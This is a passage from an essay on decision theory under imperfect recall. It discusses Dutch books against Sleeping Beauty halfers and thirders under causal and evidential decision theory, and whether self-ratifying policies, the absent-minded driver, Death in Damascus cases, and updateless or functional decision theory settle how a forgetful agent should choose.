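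Piccione and Rubinstein call this unfavourable gamble "a sort of money pump", but the halfer still wins 1.1 half the time. To guarantee her a loss, the bookmaker needs a second bet that pays him when she wins the first. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes a Dutch book from Hitchcock that includes such a bet. On Sunday, Beauty can pay 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. At each waking, she can pay 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads.

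| Bet | Net result on heads | Net result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Monday waking | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday waking | no waking | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer who follows CDT finds each of these bets exactly fair, so she would accept them all at a slightly better price. A thirder refuses the waking bet because she expects to lose 10/3 on it.

As Conitzer recounts, Draper and Pust noticed that a halfer who follows EDT also refuses. She assumes that if she buys now, she buys at every waking, so she expects to win 10 on heads and lose 20 on tails. In *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, Draper and Pust (2008) therefore construct another Dutch book, in which the bookmaker tells Beauty that it is Monday before offering the later bet. This book works against halfers who then raise their probability for heads. Their decision theory makes no difference, because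 the bookmaker sells each bet only once. The book fails against double halfers, who still give heads a probability of 1/2.

### Which pairings escape

Briggs (2010), in *Putting a Value on Beauty*, proves that agents who combine thirder beliefs with CDT, or halfer beliefs with EDT, are immune to such books. Suppose a course of events W has ordinary probability P(W) and includes N(W) wakings, and each purchase of a bet yields a net X(W). An agent who buys at every waking gets N(W)X(W) in W, so buying is profitable on average if the sum of P(W)N(W)X(W) over all W is positive.

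The causal thirder applies this rule because her probability for W is proportional to P(W)N(W), and she counts the result of one purchase. The evidential halfer applies it because her probability for W is P(W), and she counts the result of N(W) purchases. The causal halfer and the evidential thirder use the wrong weights.

| Beliefs | Decision theory | Weight on one bet's result in W | Immune? |
|---|---|---|---|
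| Thirder | CDT | P(W) × N(W) | Yes |
| Halfer | EDT | P(W) × N(W) | Yes |
| Halfer | CDT | P(W) | No |
| Thirder | EDT | P(W) × N(W)² | No |

Briggs also gives a Dutch book against the evidential thirder. Bets such as the following are enough to exploit her. Before the experiment, she accepts an even bet of 8 on heads. At each waking, she is offered a bet that wins 3 on tails and loses 10 on heads. She values accepting at 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 10 = 2/3, so she accepts. This valuation counts the second tails waking twice, since it raises both her credence in tails to 2/3 and her winnings on tails to 6. In total, she loses 2 whether the coin lands heads (8 − 10) or tails (6 − 8).

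*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this result to defend halfers, arguing that CDT is the wrong decision theory for Beauty and that her beliefs are not the problem. But the Dutch books show only that the causal halfer's beliefs and decision theory are incompatible. As Conitzer observes, a causal thirder could say that the evidential halfer makes two mistakes that happen to cancel out, one about probabilities and one about consequences.

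### A sure loss for a causal thirder

Since the test of self-ratification uses CDT and thirder beliefs, Briggs's result seems to protect agents who follow self-ratifying policies. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer gives conditions under which it does. Beauty must know from the start which bets the bookmaker will offer, and the bookmaker must offer the same bet throughout an information set. Her betting must not affect her later wakings or the results of other bets. Her bets then make up an additive game, in which a causal thirder maximises her ex ante expected payoff. She could get 0 by refusing every bet, so she never accepts a sure loss.

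Korzukhin (2020) nevertheless argues in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* that a thirder who follows causal decision theory can suffer a sure loss in a generalised Sleeping Beauty problem. By Conitzer's result, the bets that produce this loss must break at least one of his conditions.

A policy that is best in advance ratifies itself, and this theorem also limits what a book of this kind can establish. An agent who may refuse every bet always has a policy worth at least 0, so the policy that is best in advance can't lead to a sure loss. If a self-ratifying policy does lead to one, the agent has overlooked a better self-ratifying policy, unless she can't randomise or the usual kind of decision tree doesn't fit the problem. A comment on *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* supports the view that a better policy was overlooked in Korzukhin's case, since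 it cites the paper for examples of other policies consistent with CDT and thirder beliefs.

A game of Conitzer's called Three Awakenings illustrates both the overlooked policy and the exception. Beauty wakes on three days, whatever happens, and presses Left or Right each time. If we subtract 200 from all of Conitzer's payoffs and treat pressing Right as accepting a bet, her total depends on how many bets she accepts:

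| Bets accepted | Total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 |
| 3 | −100 |

Conitzer supposes that Beauty expects her choices on the other two days to match each other. If she refuses on those days, accepting now gets her 100 instead of 0. If she accepts on those days, accepting now leaves her with −100 instead of −200. A causal agent therefore accepts in either case, and since Beauty reasons the same way every day, she is certain to lose 100.

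Her beliefs about the day can't be at fault. There is no coin, and halfers and thirders agree that each day has probability 1/3. The trouble comes from her decision theory, and whether she can avoid it depends on whether she can randomise. If she accepts with probability p each day, her ex ante expected utility is

V(p) = 300p − 1,200p² + 800p³.

Three policies are self-ratifying. Accepting with probability about 0.15 is the best policy and is worth about 21. Always accepting is worth −100, and accepting with probability about 0.85 is worth about −121. Beauty can follow CDT and avoid the loss, but if she already expects to accept every day, CDT gives her no reason to change. She would avoid the loss if she followed a rule of choosing the best self-ratifying policy in advance.

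If Beauty can't randomise, no such rule will help, because always accepting is the only self-ratifying pure policy. Refusing every day would be better, but if that were her policy, she would want to deviate by accepting once. An evidential agent refuses, since she compares −100 from always accepting with 0 from always refusing.

Korzukhin says CDT fails because it lets the values of "epistemically impossible outcomes" influence a decision. This diagnosis fits Three Awakenings. Beauty accepts to avoid the −200 she would get from two acceptances and one refusal, but if she is sure that she acts the same way every day, she knows this won't happen. A causal decision theorist could reply that checking whether a policy ratifies itself always involves imagining a departure from it. To judge whether accepting is worthwhile, Beauty needs to know what refusing would cause, even if she is sure she won't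 refuse.

Korzukhin concludes that this Dutch book, combined with Briggs's against evidential thirders, counts against thirder beliefs under either decision theory. Combined with Hitchcock's against causal halfers, it also counts against CDT under either set of beliefs. That would leave only halfer beliefs with EDT.

### A sure loss for an evidential agent

Conitzer's Dutch book shows that evidential halfers can also be led into a sure loss. Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking, so Conitzer varies it. She wakes on Monday and Tuesday in coloured rooms and can't remember on Tuesday that she has already woken. A fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's (black after white, white after black).

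Before the experiment, the bookmaker offers a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands grey. In every white or black room, he offers a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin lands opposite. He makes no offer in a grey room.

| Bet | Second coin lands grey | Second coin lands opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| Monday's room | −24 | +9 |
| Tuesday's room | no bet | +9 |
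| Total | −2 | −2 |

Before the experiment, everyone should accept the bet because its expected gain is 1. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. The sequence of rooms could be white then grey, white then black, or black then white. Each sequence contains one white room, so both halfers and thirders assign probability 1/3 to each, and probability 2/3 to the second coin having landed opposite.

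A causal agent values the bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses. An evidential agent notices that white and black are interchangeable in the problem, so if she accepts here, she would surely accept in a black room too. She therefore expects to win 18 if the coin landed opposite, and values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She accepts it in both rooms and loses 2 for certain.

Her mistake is to ignore the sequence of black then grey, which she has ruled out because she is in a white room. That is the only sequence in which accepting in a black room loses her money, so she counts only what accepting there gains her after "opposite". Before the experiment, she would have seen that the policy of accepting in both rooms loses 3 on average.

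Beauty could avoid the loss by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about her choice in a black one, as the companion theorem for evidential halfers assumes. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, since she might have learned from a neurological examination that colour does not affect her decisions. He also notes that the Dutch book works even if she is only 99% confident that she would make the same choice in both rooms.

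The problem can also arise without forgetting. Conitzer replaces the agent with psychological twins who share a bank account. One twin wakes whenever Beauty would have been in a white room, and the other whenever she would have been in a black one. If both follow EDT, they lose to the same Dutch book. He is less sure that this makes them irrational, since a sure loss is less clearly a failure for a group than for one person. But the twins don't have the usual excuse that the members of a group want different things.

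In the discussion of Taylor's post, Oesterheld replies that an agent should identify with everything that is perfectly correlated with her. One way to work this out is for Beauty, in a white room, to count the white and black wakings together when she forms halfer beliefs. She then still gives the second coin even odds and values the bet at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, as she did in advance.

Conitzer considers a similar proposal that groups white and black wakings together and leaves out grey ones. He objects that it is hard to justify without mentioning the bets, because beliefs about a coin should not depend on which bets a bookmaker sells. Oesterheld could answer that the correlation justifies the grouping, and he notes that he had other reasons for the proposal. But he doubts that EDT can coordinate choices across observations well. An agent may prefer one policy after one observation and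 a different policy after another, and he thinks she needs the ex ante perspective to rank whole policies consistently.

### What a loss can show about beliefs

Philosophers have often hoped to settle the dispute between halfers and thirders by seeing which side loses money. *De se belief and rational choice* (Shaw 2013) uses a game to argue for halfers. Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails, and presses Left or Right each time. On heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. On tails, pressing Left every time pays $100 and pressing Right every time pays $200. If she presses Left at some tails wakings and Right at others, she gets $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right.

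A thirder gives heads probability 1/5. A causal thirder who expects to press Left at any other wakings values pressing Left now at $160 and Right at $180. If she expects to press Right at them, she values Left at $180 and Right at $200. So she presses Right either way and gets $200, although always pressing Left would earn $250 on average.

The thirder's apparent mistake depends on Shaw's ban on randomising. If Beauty can randomise, the best policy to choose in advance is to press Left with probability about 0.91, which is worth about $252. For a thirder, this policy is self-ratifying, and so is always pressing Right. Her beliefs are therefore compatible with a better policy than the one Shaw recommends.

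Conitzer gives a more general reason to distrust such arguments by adding a biased coin to Three Awakenings. The game is unchanged with probability 99%; otherwise, Beauty gets 100 for each refusal. If she has the odds right and expects to act the same way every day, she accepts every time and usually loses 100. If she had the odds backwards, she would refuse every time and do better, but nobody would conclude that the backwards odds were correct.

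Other objections apply to diachronic Dutch books in general. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, describes van Fraassen's argument that agents who violate a principle called Reflection can be led into a sure loss. Reflection requires, roughly, that an agent's present beliefs match those she expects to hold later. Some authors find the principle implausible and conclude that something must be wrong with diachronic Dutch books. A thirder violates Reflection, because on Sunday she gives heads probability 1/2 while knowing that she will later give it 1/3. Yet the obvious book against her fails unless the bookmaker knows the day. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejects drawing conclusions about rational beliefs from how rational agents behave over time.

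*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* disputes that an agent who can be exploited must be irrational. In one of its examples, a causal agent paired with another causal agent can be exploited, but she would face an expected loss of $15 if she alone acted differently. A Dutch book is supposed to reveal inconsistent attitudes, and hers are consistent even though she loses money. Always accepting in Three Awakenings can be defended in the same way, since refusing just once would leave Beauty worse off. But this defense is weaker for a single agent than for two strangers, because she could have chosen her policy for all three days in advance.

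The bets that remain after these objections still give thirders some support. In *Bayesian Beauty*, Milano argues that a standard Bayesian model can represent Beauty's problem, and that thirder beliefs avoid diachronic Dutch books because they satisfy the usual principles of rationality in that model. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) rejects the assumption that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets, but still finds that thirders avoid such books and halfers do not when both use a betting strategy that is best in the long run.

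Conitzer thinks his result about independent bets favours thirders but isn't decisive, because a committed halfer could deny that Beauty should still care about her ex ante expected payoff once she has woken. To link beliefs and choices more closely, Conitzer imagines a Beauty who cares only about the immediate future and receives chocolate as soon as she chooses. With independent bets, her other choices would no longer matter to her, so each choice would directly reveal her beliefs. But he suspects that such a restricted case would tell us little that we couldn't learn by asking her what she believes.

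## Whether self-ratification is a good criterion for choosing a policy

In Three Awakenings, Beauty can follow a self-ratifying policy and be certain to lose 100. How much this counts against self-ratification depends on how we use it. We might claim that a rational policy must be self-ratifying, but may have to meet other requirements too. We might claim that any self-ratifying policy is rational, in which case Beauty makes no mistake. Or we might use self-ratification only to rule out some policies, and choose among the rest by another standard.

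### Whether a rational policy must ratify itself

One attraction of Jeffrey's proposal that agents should choose ratifiable options was that it might reconcile EDT with CDT. An EDT agent who plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin and may choose only ratifiable options can't cooperate, so she defects, as CDT recommends. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, recounts that Lewis and Skyrms argued in the early 1980s that such attempts at reconciliation fail, and that Huttegger has since used a model of how agents deliberate to reconcile the two theories' advice.

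If a forgetful agent can randomise freely, requiring her policy to be self-ratifying never rules out the policy that is best in advance. The reason for the requirement is that a causal thirder who knows her policy is not self-ratifying can see an act that would serve her better, so she can keep to the policy only by ignoring her own judgement.

The requirement is a problem when no available option meets it. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) give a numerical version of the story of the traveller and Death. A woman in Damascus values her life at $1,000. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she dies if Death is in the same city. Death predicted her choice perfectly and fixed his destination yesterday. Neither act is ratifiable. If she is sure she will stay, she expects to meet Death in Damascus and would do better to flee, and if she is sure she will flee,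 she would do better to stay.

Arntzenius and Joyce answer with Skyrms's 1990 model of deliberation. Suppose the woman starts out 90% confident that she will stay. Staying then has an expected value of $100, and fleeing $899. Noticing that fleeing looks better makes her more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo, so she has to evaluate her options again. If she adjusts gradually, her confidence that she will stay settles at 50.05%, where each act has an expected value of $499.50. According to Levinstein and Soares, Joyce then permits either act, while Arntzenius thinks CDT determines only what she should believe.

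This still requires stability, but of her state of mind instead of her act. In a 2021 post, Schwarz describes a case where even this version fails. Death now predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but his sister will kill the agent if she ends up unsure what to do. Neither city is a ratifiable choice, although choosing one outright gives her a 40% chance of survival and balanced uncertainty gives her none. Schwarz considers the view that everything is then forbidden. His earlier post *Dicing with death* (2017) calls a similar verdict odd and suggests that decision theory might instead give no answer or add a rule for choosing among unstable states.

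The absent-minded driver has the same difficulty if he must toss one of two coins, which make him continue with probability 1/2 and 3/4. If he expects to use the 1/2 coin, continuing looks better, so he wants the 3/4 coin. If he expects to use the 3/4 coin, exiting looks better, so he wants the 1/2 coin. Neither coin is self-ratifying, so a driver who insisted on self-ratification could not choose the 3/4 coin for its higher expected payoff in advance, which is 1.3125 compared with 1.25 for the 1/2 coin.

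Schwarz seems right to complain, in his 2008 draft, that the one-act test does not rank the other coins. He also claimed that the test has no solution if the first exit pays 1, as the motel does, but this is true only if the driver has no coin with p = 1/2. With these payoffs, exiting scores 1 + 4p and continuing scores 4 − 2p, which are equal at p = 1/2, also the best policy in advance.

Schwarz also suggested measuring degrees of ratifiability by how close the payoff the agent expects after deciding is to the payoff she expected before. This would let her rank coins even when none is ratifiable. However, a bad policy can rank highly, because deciding on it may barely change the payoff she expects. For example, if the driver whose second intersection depends on a coin is already sure that he always continues, deciding to continue doesn't change the payoff he expects.

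Self-ratification is therefore a doubtful requirement for agents with limited options. It is safe for agents who can randomise freely, but it never changes the choice of those who already choose the best policy in advance.

### Whether every self-ratifying policy is rational

The claim that passing the test is enough also has some merit. If the driver with the coin is sure that he always continues, then continuing is his best act at every intersection he reaches, so nobody could fault any particular act of his. He still earns 2.5 per trip when he could have earned 3.

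Deliberation of the kind Skyrms described would not help the driver. Small departures from his policy of 0.6 tend to grow, so he ends up always exiting if he starts out less than 60% confident that he will continue, and always continuing if he starts out more confident. Two drivers with the same map, preferences and method of reasoning can therefore get payoffs half a unit apart on every trip because they started with different guesses about whether they would continue.

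A defender could answer that both drivers reasoned correctly from where they began, like the two friends at the worse café. But a friend has to respond to another person's expectations, which she can't change by thinking, whereas the driver is predicting what his own reasoning will produce at another intersection. If he expects to continue only because he happens to feel confident that he will, he has a poor reason to give up half a unit per trip.

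Aumann and colleagues do not claim that passing the one-act test is enough. They grant that agents who each take the others' acts as given may miss the best policy. Their answer, as Piccione and Rubinstein report it, is that the driver must coordinate his acts at the planning stage. On this view, he chooses a policy in the bar, and the one-act test describes what he can sensibly reconsider on the road.

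### What the test adds to a plan

This division of labour looks like the third claim, that self-ratification narrows the set of policies and another criterion chooses among them. If that criterion is ex ante expected utility, the self-ratification test doesn't affect the choice wherever the theorem holds, because the best self-ratifying policy is also the best policy overall.

The self-ratification test is instead useful for showing that an agent who follows CDT and has thirder beliefs can carry out the best plan without binding herself to it. She needs no promise, guard or special respect for past decisions, because each act in the plan will look acceptable to her even if she reconsiders at every decision point.

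But the agent could also use a different standard to choose among the self-ratifying policies. If the driver with the coin picks the one with the higher value at an intersection, he picks always continuing, since 10/3 is more than 3. So the two standards lead to different choices, and self-ratification can't decide between the policies because both are self-ratifying.

### The charge of circularity

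The policy that is best in advance has the highest expected utility as calculated in advance, so citing that utility as a reason to follow the policy assumes the standpoint in dispute. The reader who commented on Taylor's post saw this problem and looked for reasons that avoid it. The opposing view has the same weakness, since a driver who defends always continuing by citing its value at an intersection assumes the standpoint he has there.

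The original debate did not settle this question. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best plan the normative rule, but they leave the paradox open and report that Lipman and Binmore both argue that a different policy may be reasonable. Binmore also holds that the right way to proceed will stay mysterious until theorists have satisfactory models of players as algorithms, and Piccione and Rubinstein agree.

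A model of this kind would have to specify what the agent can reconsider, and when. If a program looks up a stored policy and executes it, it never reconsiders the policy, so self-ratification is irrelevant. If it recalculates at every decision point, it will abandon a policy that isn't self-ratifying. Lambert and colleagues find it conceptually difficult to make sense of control over one's future acts in many games with imperfect recall. This favours models in which the agent reconsiders only her present act, but it doesn't settle which self-ratifying policy she should have.

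Adding up payoffs over many runs is a nearly neutral way to compare policies for the driver with the coin, but less so for the agent whom Omega asks for $100. The driver collects one payoff per trip and reaches an intersection on every trip, so he has little reason to object when we point out that a hundred trips bring him 300 instead of 250. The agent has a better objection, because the money that would make paying worthwhile arrives only after tosses that land heads, and she knows that hers landed tails.

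### Reasons to judge a policy in advance

One of the commenter's reasons is stability. An agent who ranks policies in advance doesn't want to change how she chooses or hide evidence from herself, whereas agents who judge from inside a situation sometimes want to do both. An evidential thirder about to drive the road with the coin knows in the bar that he will continue at every intersection, and he would sacrifice up to half a unit of payoff to make himself exit. An evidential agent who expects to refuse Omega after tails would rather decide before she hears how the coin landed, because she would then agree to pay if it was tails, and her expected payoff would be $4,950 instead of nothing.

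These are good reasons for someone choosing a policy before the problem begins. An agent whom Omega has already asked for the money can accept them and still refuse to pay, because she can no longer avoid the evidence. She has to take them seriously only if she expects more choices of this kind. Stability also does not distinguish the best policy from worse ones once the trip has started. A driver who has always continued would keep his policy even if he could change it for the rest of the trip.

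The commenter also appeals to views on which other possibilities are real. According to modal realism, all possible worlds are as real as our own, and under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch. If the coin lands both ways, the agent who pays Omega has a counterpart who receives $10,000, and it seems parochial of her to ignore that gain.

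This could persuade someone who is already in the situation, but it needs an ethical premise as well as a metaphysical one. She might believe that her counterpart exists and still prefer to keep her own $100. She also has to decide what deserves equal weight. The driver with the coin exits if he gives equal weight to every trip, but continues if he gives equal weight to every arrival at an intersection.

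Another suggestion is that assigning probabilities to one's own location may make no sense. An agent who believes this can't compute the value of 10/3, and ranking policies in advance is one of the few methods she has left. But the agent facing Omega knows where she is. She refuses because she has learned how the coin landed, so doubts about self-location don't give her a reason to pay.

The appeal to simplicity is easier for everyone to accept. A planner gives each run its ordinary probability and does not need to choose between halfer and thirder beliefs. But simplicity is no advantage if the rule maximises the wrong quantity. The commenter concedes that a planner could in principle reproduce the choices of someone who judges from inside by giving some runs more weight. Simplicity favours equal weights as a default, but an agent who cares more about some runs than others has no reason to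 stop. The rule is also hard to apply, even though it is simple to state, because finding the best policy is NP-hard.

### Problems in which the agent cannot randomise freely

The commenter's last reason, for which they cite Levinstein and Soares, is that ranking policies in advance works better when the agent can't randomise. But not all of Levinstein and Soares's examples count against self-ratification. In Death on Olympus, the traveller can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus or climb Mount Olympus. Surviving is worth $1,000 to her. Climbing costs $1,001, and if she dies on the mountain, she has a conversation with the gods worth $1,501 to her.

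| Her choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, the traveller would do better in either city than on the mountain. Standard CDT therefore rules out climbing, and she goes to a city and dies, with a payoff of 0. If she climbed, Death would be on the mountain too, and she would get 500. Levinstein and Soares conclude that standard CDT overlooks how Death's location depends on the traveller's choice.

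They also say that Death effectively runs a copy of the traveller in his mind. If we include this copy in the decision tree, climbing is self-ratifying. Suppose her policy is to climb and she considers going to Aleppo instead. If she is the real traveller, she escapes and gets 1,000. If she is the copy, she sends Death to Aleppo, and the real traveller climbs and survives with a payoff of −1. If she is equally likely to be either, going to Aleppo has an expected value of 499.50, just less than the 500 she gets from climbing.

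Ahmed's Random Coin is a harder case for the test. The traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, this time for free, and a stranger offers to sell her a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee everything, including whether she buys the coin and the result of any toss she does in her head, except how the stranger's coin will land. If she buys the coin and lets it choose the city, she survives half the time, so buying is worth $499. If she doesn't buy it, she is sure to die. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse the coin. But under CDT she should not buy it, because whatever she believes about where Death is, one of the cities has an expected value of at least $500.

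Buying the coin still fails the test when the case includes a copy of the traveller. Suppose her policy is to buy, and Death picks a city at random when he foresees this. If she is the real traveller, going straight to Aleppo is worth $500, because she saves the price of the coin. If she is the copy, going to Aleppo sends Death there, but the real traveller still buys the coin and expects $499. If she is equally likely to be either, departing from the policy is worth $499.50, which is 50 cents more than buying. Always staying and always fleeing each fail by $1,000, since a single departure by either the copy or the traveller would save her life, so no policy passes. The theorem doesn't apply, because she can't randomize her choice independently of the copy's.

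Someone who ranks the policies in advance compares $499 with $0 and buys the coin. This is an advantage over the one-act test, but it doesn't favour deciding at the bar over deciding on the road, because an evidential agent who has already met Death makes the same comparison and also buys. Similarly, in the pure version of the driver's problem, both the planner and the evidential driver continue.

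A different example does separate the two. An honest predictor writes to a homeowner that exactly one of two things is true: either her house has no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000 after reading the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. Termites would cost her $1,000,000. An evidential agent pays, because paying would mean that her house has no termites. Judged in advance, a policy of paying is worse than a policy of refusing, because it never prevents termites and costs her $1,000 whenever the house has none.

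Levinstein and Soares recommend refusing the blackmail, buying the coin and climbing the mountain. They derive this advice from functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent imagines her decision procedure giving a different output and asks what else would change. Death's prediction would change, because it depends on her procedure, but the termites would not. To apply FDT in general, she would need to know what would be true if a procedure gave an output that it does not give, and Levinstein and Soares admit that nobody has a full theory of this. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's account of FDT is wrong. The driver's problem avoids the difficulty because its decision tree shows everywhere his policy operates.

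### Coordinating with oneself

An agent with several self-ratifying policies is like a group of players who need to settle on the same equilibrium, with one player for each visit to a decision point. The discussion of the online post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* contains a two-person version of the case where the forgetful agent needs her choices to match. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two buttons. They win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing otherwise.

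Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo. Almost everyone can see that Alice and Bob should both press button 2, but both pressing button 1 is also a Nash equilibrium, and the definition of equilibrium gives neither of them a reason to expect the other to press one button rather than the other.

Harsanyi and Selten proposed payoff dominance, the principle that if one equilibrium is better for every player than the others, they should play that one. This gives the right answer in Hi-Lo, but it does not explain why Alice should follow the principle, since she benefits from doing so only if Bob does too. Theories of team reasoning, which Sugden and Bacharach developed, explain this by having Alice ask what she and Bob should do together instead of what she should do. She sees that they should both press button 2, so she presses it.

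*Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* applies this idea to a single person over time, to explain how people resist temptation when standard decision theory suggests that they will always give in. The idea suits a forgetful agent even better, because the driver's visits to the two intersections lead to a single payoff, while a dieter's present and future selves may want different things. If the driver asks at an intersection what he should do at all the intersections he reaches, the answer is the policy that is best in advance.

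Both principles are still subject to the dispute about standpoints. To apply payoff dominance, a player must choose when to compare the payoffs. In the example of the red and green rooms, going on from red and choosing right in green has the higher value in both rooms. A player who applies payoff dominance in either room, using the values she sees there, will therefore select this policy, even though it is worse before the coin toss.

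Team reasoning requires deciding who belongs to the team. In Psy-Kosh's problem, a decider answers no if she asks what all ten people should have planned, but yes if she asks only what the actual deciders should do, given what they now know. Both approaches are team reasoning, but she gets the answer that is best in advance only if she includes the bystanders and considers that she might have been one of them.

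### Updateless agents as players

*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* argues that in any game where all the players have the same utility function, everyone using UDT is a Nash equilibrium that gives them the highest expected utility they can achieve. Each player can therefore adopt UDT without first proving that the others use it. The argument covers the absent-minded driver and Psy-Kosh's problem but not the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players rank the outcomes differently.

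The first part of this applies the theorem about best policies to several players, but the theorem doesn't justify the advice to act alone. A commenter on the post points out that if the other deciders in Psy-Kosh's problem have for some reason settled on yes, you don't want to be the only one who says no. The post's author accepts that a player needs a good reason to assume that the others use UDT, and admits to being very unsure about the idea.

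The author also states the proposal as a rule that players with the same utility function should follow the simplest Nash equilibrium that maximises expected utility, however their beliefs change during the game. The word "simplest" matters when several policies are equally good. Suppose a forgetful agent has to make two matching choices, where two lefts or two rights give a utility of 2 and a mismatch gives 0. If she breaks the tie at random each time, her choices match only half the time and she averages 1. She needs a tie-breaking rule she can reproduce after forgetting, such as taking the option that comes first in the alphabet.

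Another game in the discussion shows that an agent can miss an equilibrium even when it is the only one. An experimenter tells Alice and Bob separately which button to press, and may give them different instructions. They win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Whatever the other does, each does better by obeying. The first version of UDT looks for a provable link between the payoff and what everyone who sees a particular instruction does. Someone told to press button 1 can't prove that link, because the other player may have been told to press button 2. A later version, UDT 1.1, solves the problem by evaluating complete policies, which specify an act for every instruction.

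Abram Demski, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), doubts that this success extends to separate agents. A single agent can coordinate with herself by choosing a policy from one prior, the probabilities she assigns before seeing any evidence. Separate agents may have different priors. If each agent plans from her own prior and ignores what she has learned, she also ignores most of what would help her predict the others. Demski compares this to theories of justice in which people choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, a method that fails to coordinate them if each person is behind a different veil.

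Demski also observes that most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium involve learning through repeated play, real or imagined. But repetition creates many more equilibria, some of them very bad, so it does not ensure that the players settle on a good one. In games where players want different things, updateless agents may also race to commit to a policy first, so that the others have to adapt to it. This gives each agent a reason to decide early, with less thought and information.

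These doubts don't affect the driver's case much. He has the same prior, payoff and method of reasoning at every visit, and he gains nothing by committing at one visit before another. The doubts are more serious for an organisation whose members act at different times. Even if the members share a goal, they may disagree about the probabilities, and so may also disagree about which policy is best when judged in advance.

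### An agent with no planning stage

Some agents have no chance to plan before they act. Gilboa's version of the driver's problem has no planning stage, and an agent may find herself at an intersection with a map and a list of payoffs. If Aumann and colleagues are right that the driver can coordinate only before he starts out, it is unclear what could lead such an agent to the best policy.

If, as they themselves claim, the same reasoning will convince the driver at both intersections, she can calculate V where she is and expect to reach the same result wherever else she has to choose. On the road with the coin, she finds that always exiting is best. Since she expects to exit at any other intersection too, she has no reason under the one-act test to do otherwise, and so she coordinates with herself without a planning stage.

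But she could also compare 3 with 10/3 at every intersection and always continue. Shared reasoning makes either method self-supporting, as long as she uses the same one each time. Good evidence that she usually continues could also override the calculation of V. A causal agent with such evidence would be right to continue, because she would be more than 60% confident that she would continue at the second intersection. An evidential agent with halfer beliefs would still exit, because she takes her present choice as better evidence of what she does on this trip than any record of earlier trips.

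Which method she should use depends on what she wants. If she wants the payoff at the end of the trip, she has a reason to calculate V even though she never made a plan. Every possible trip passes an intersection, so arriving at one does not rule out any trip, and she can weigh them all without caring about events that she knows did not happen. But an agent who wakes in the green room, or whom Omega asks for $100, has ruled out some of the runs that made the best policy best. She has a reason to follow that policy only if she still cares how she would have fared in those runs.
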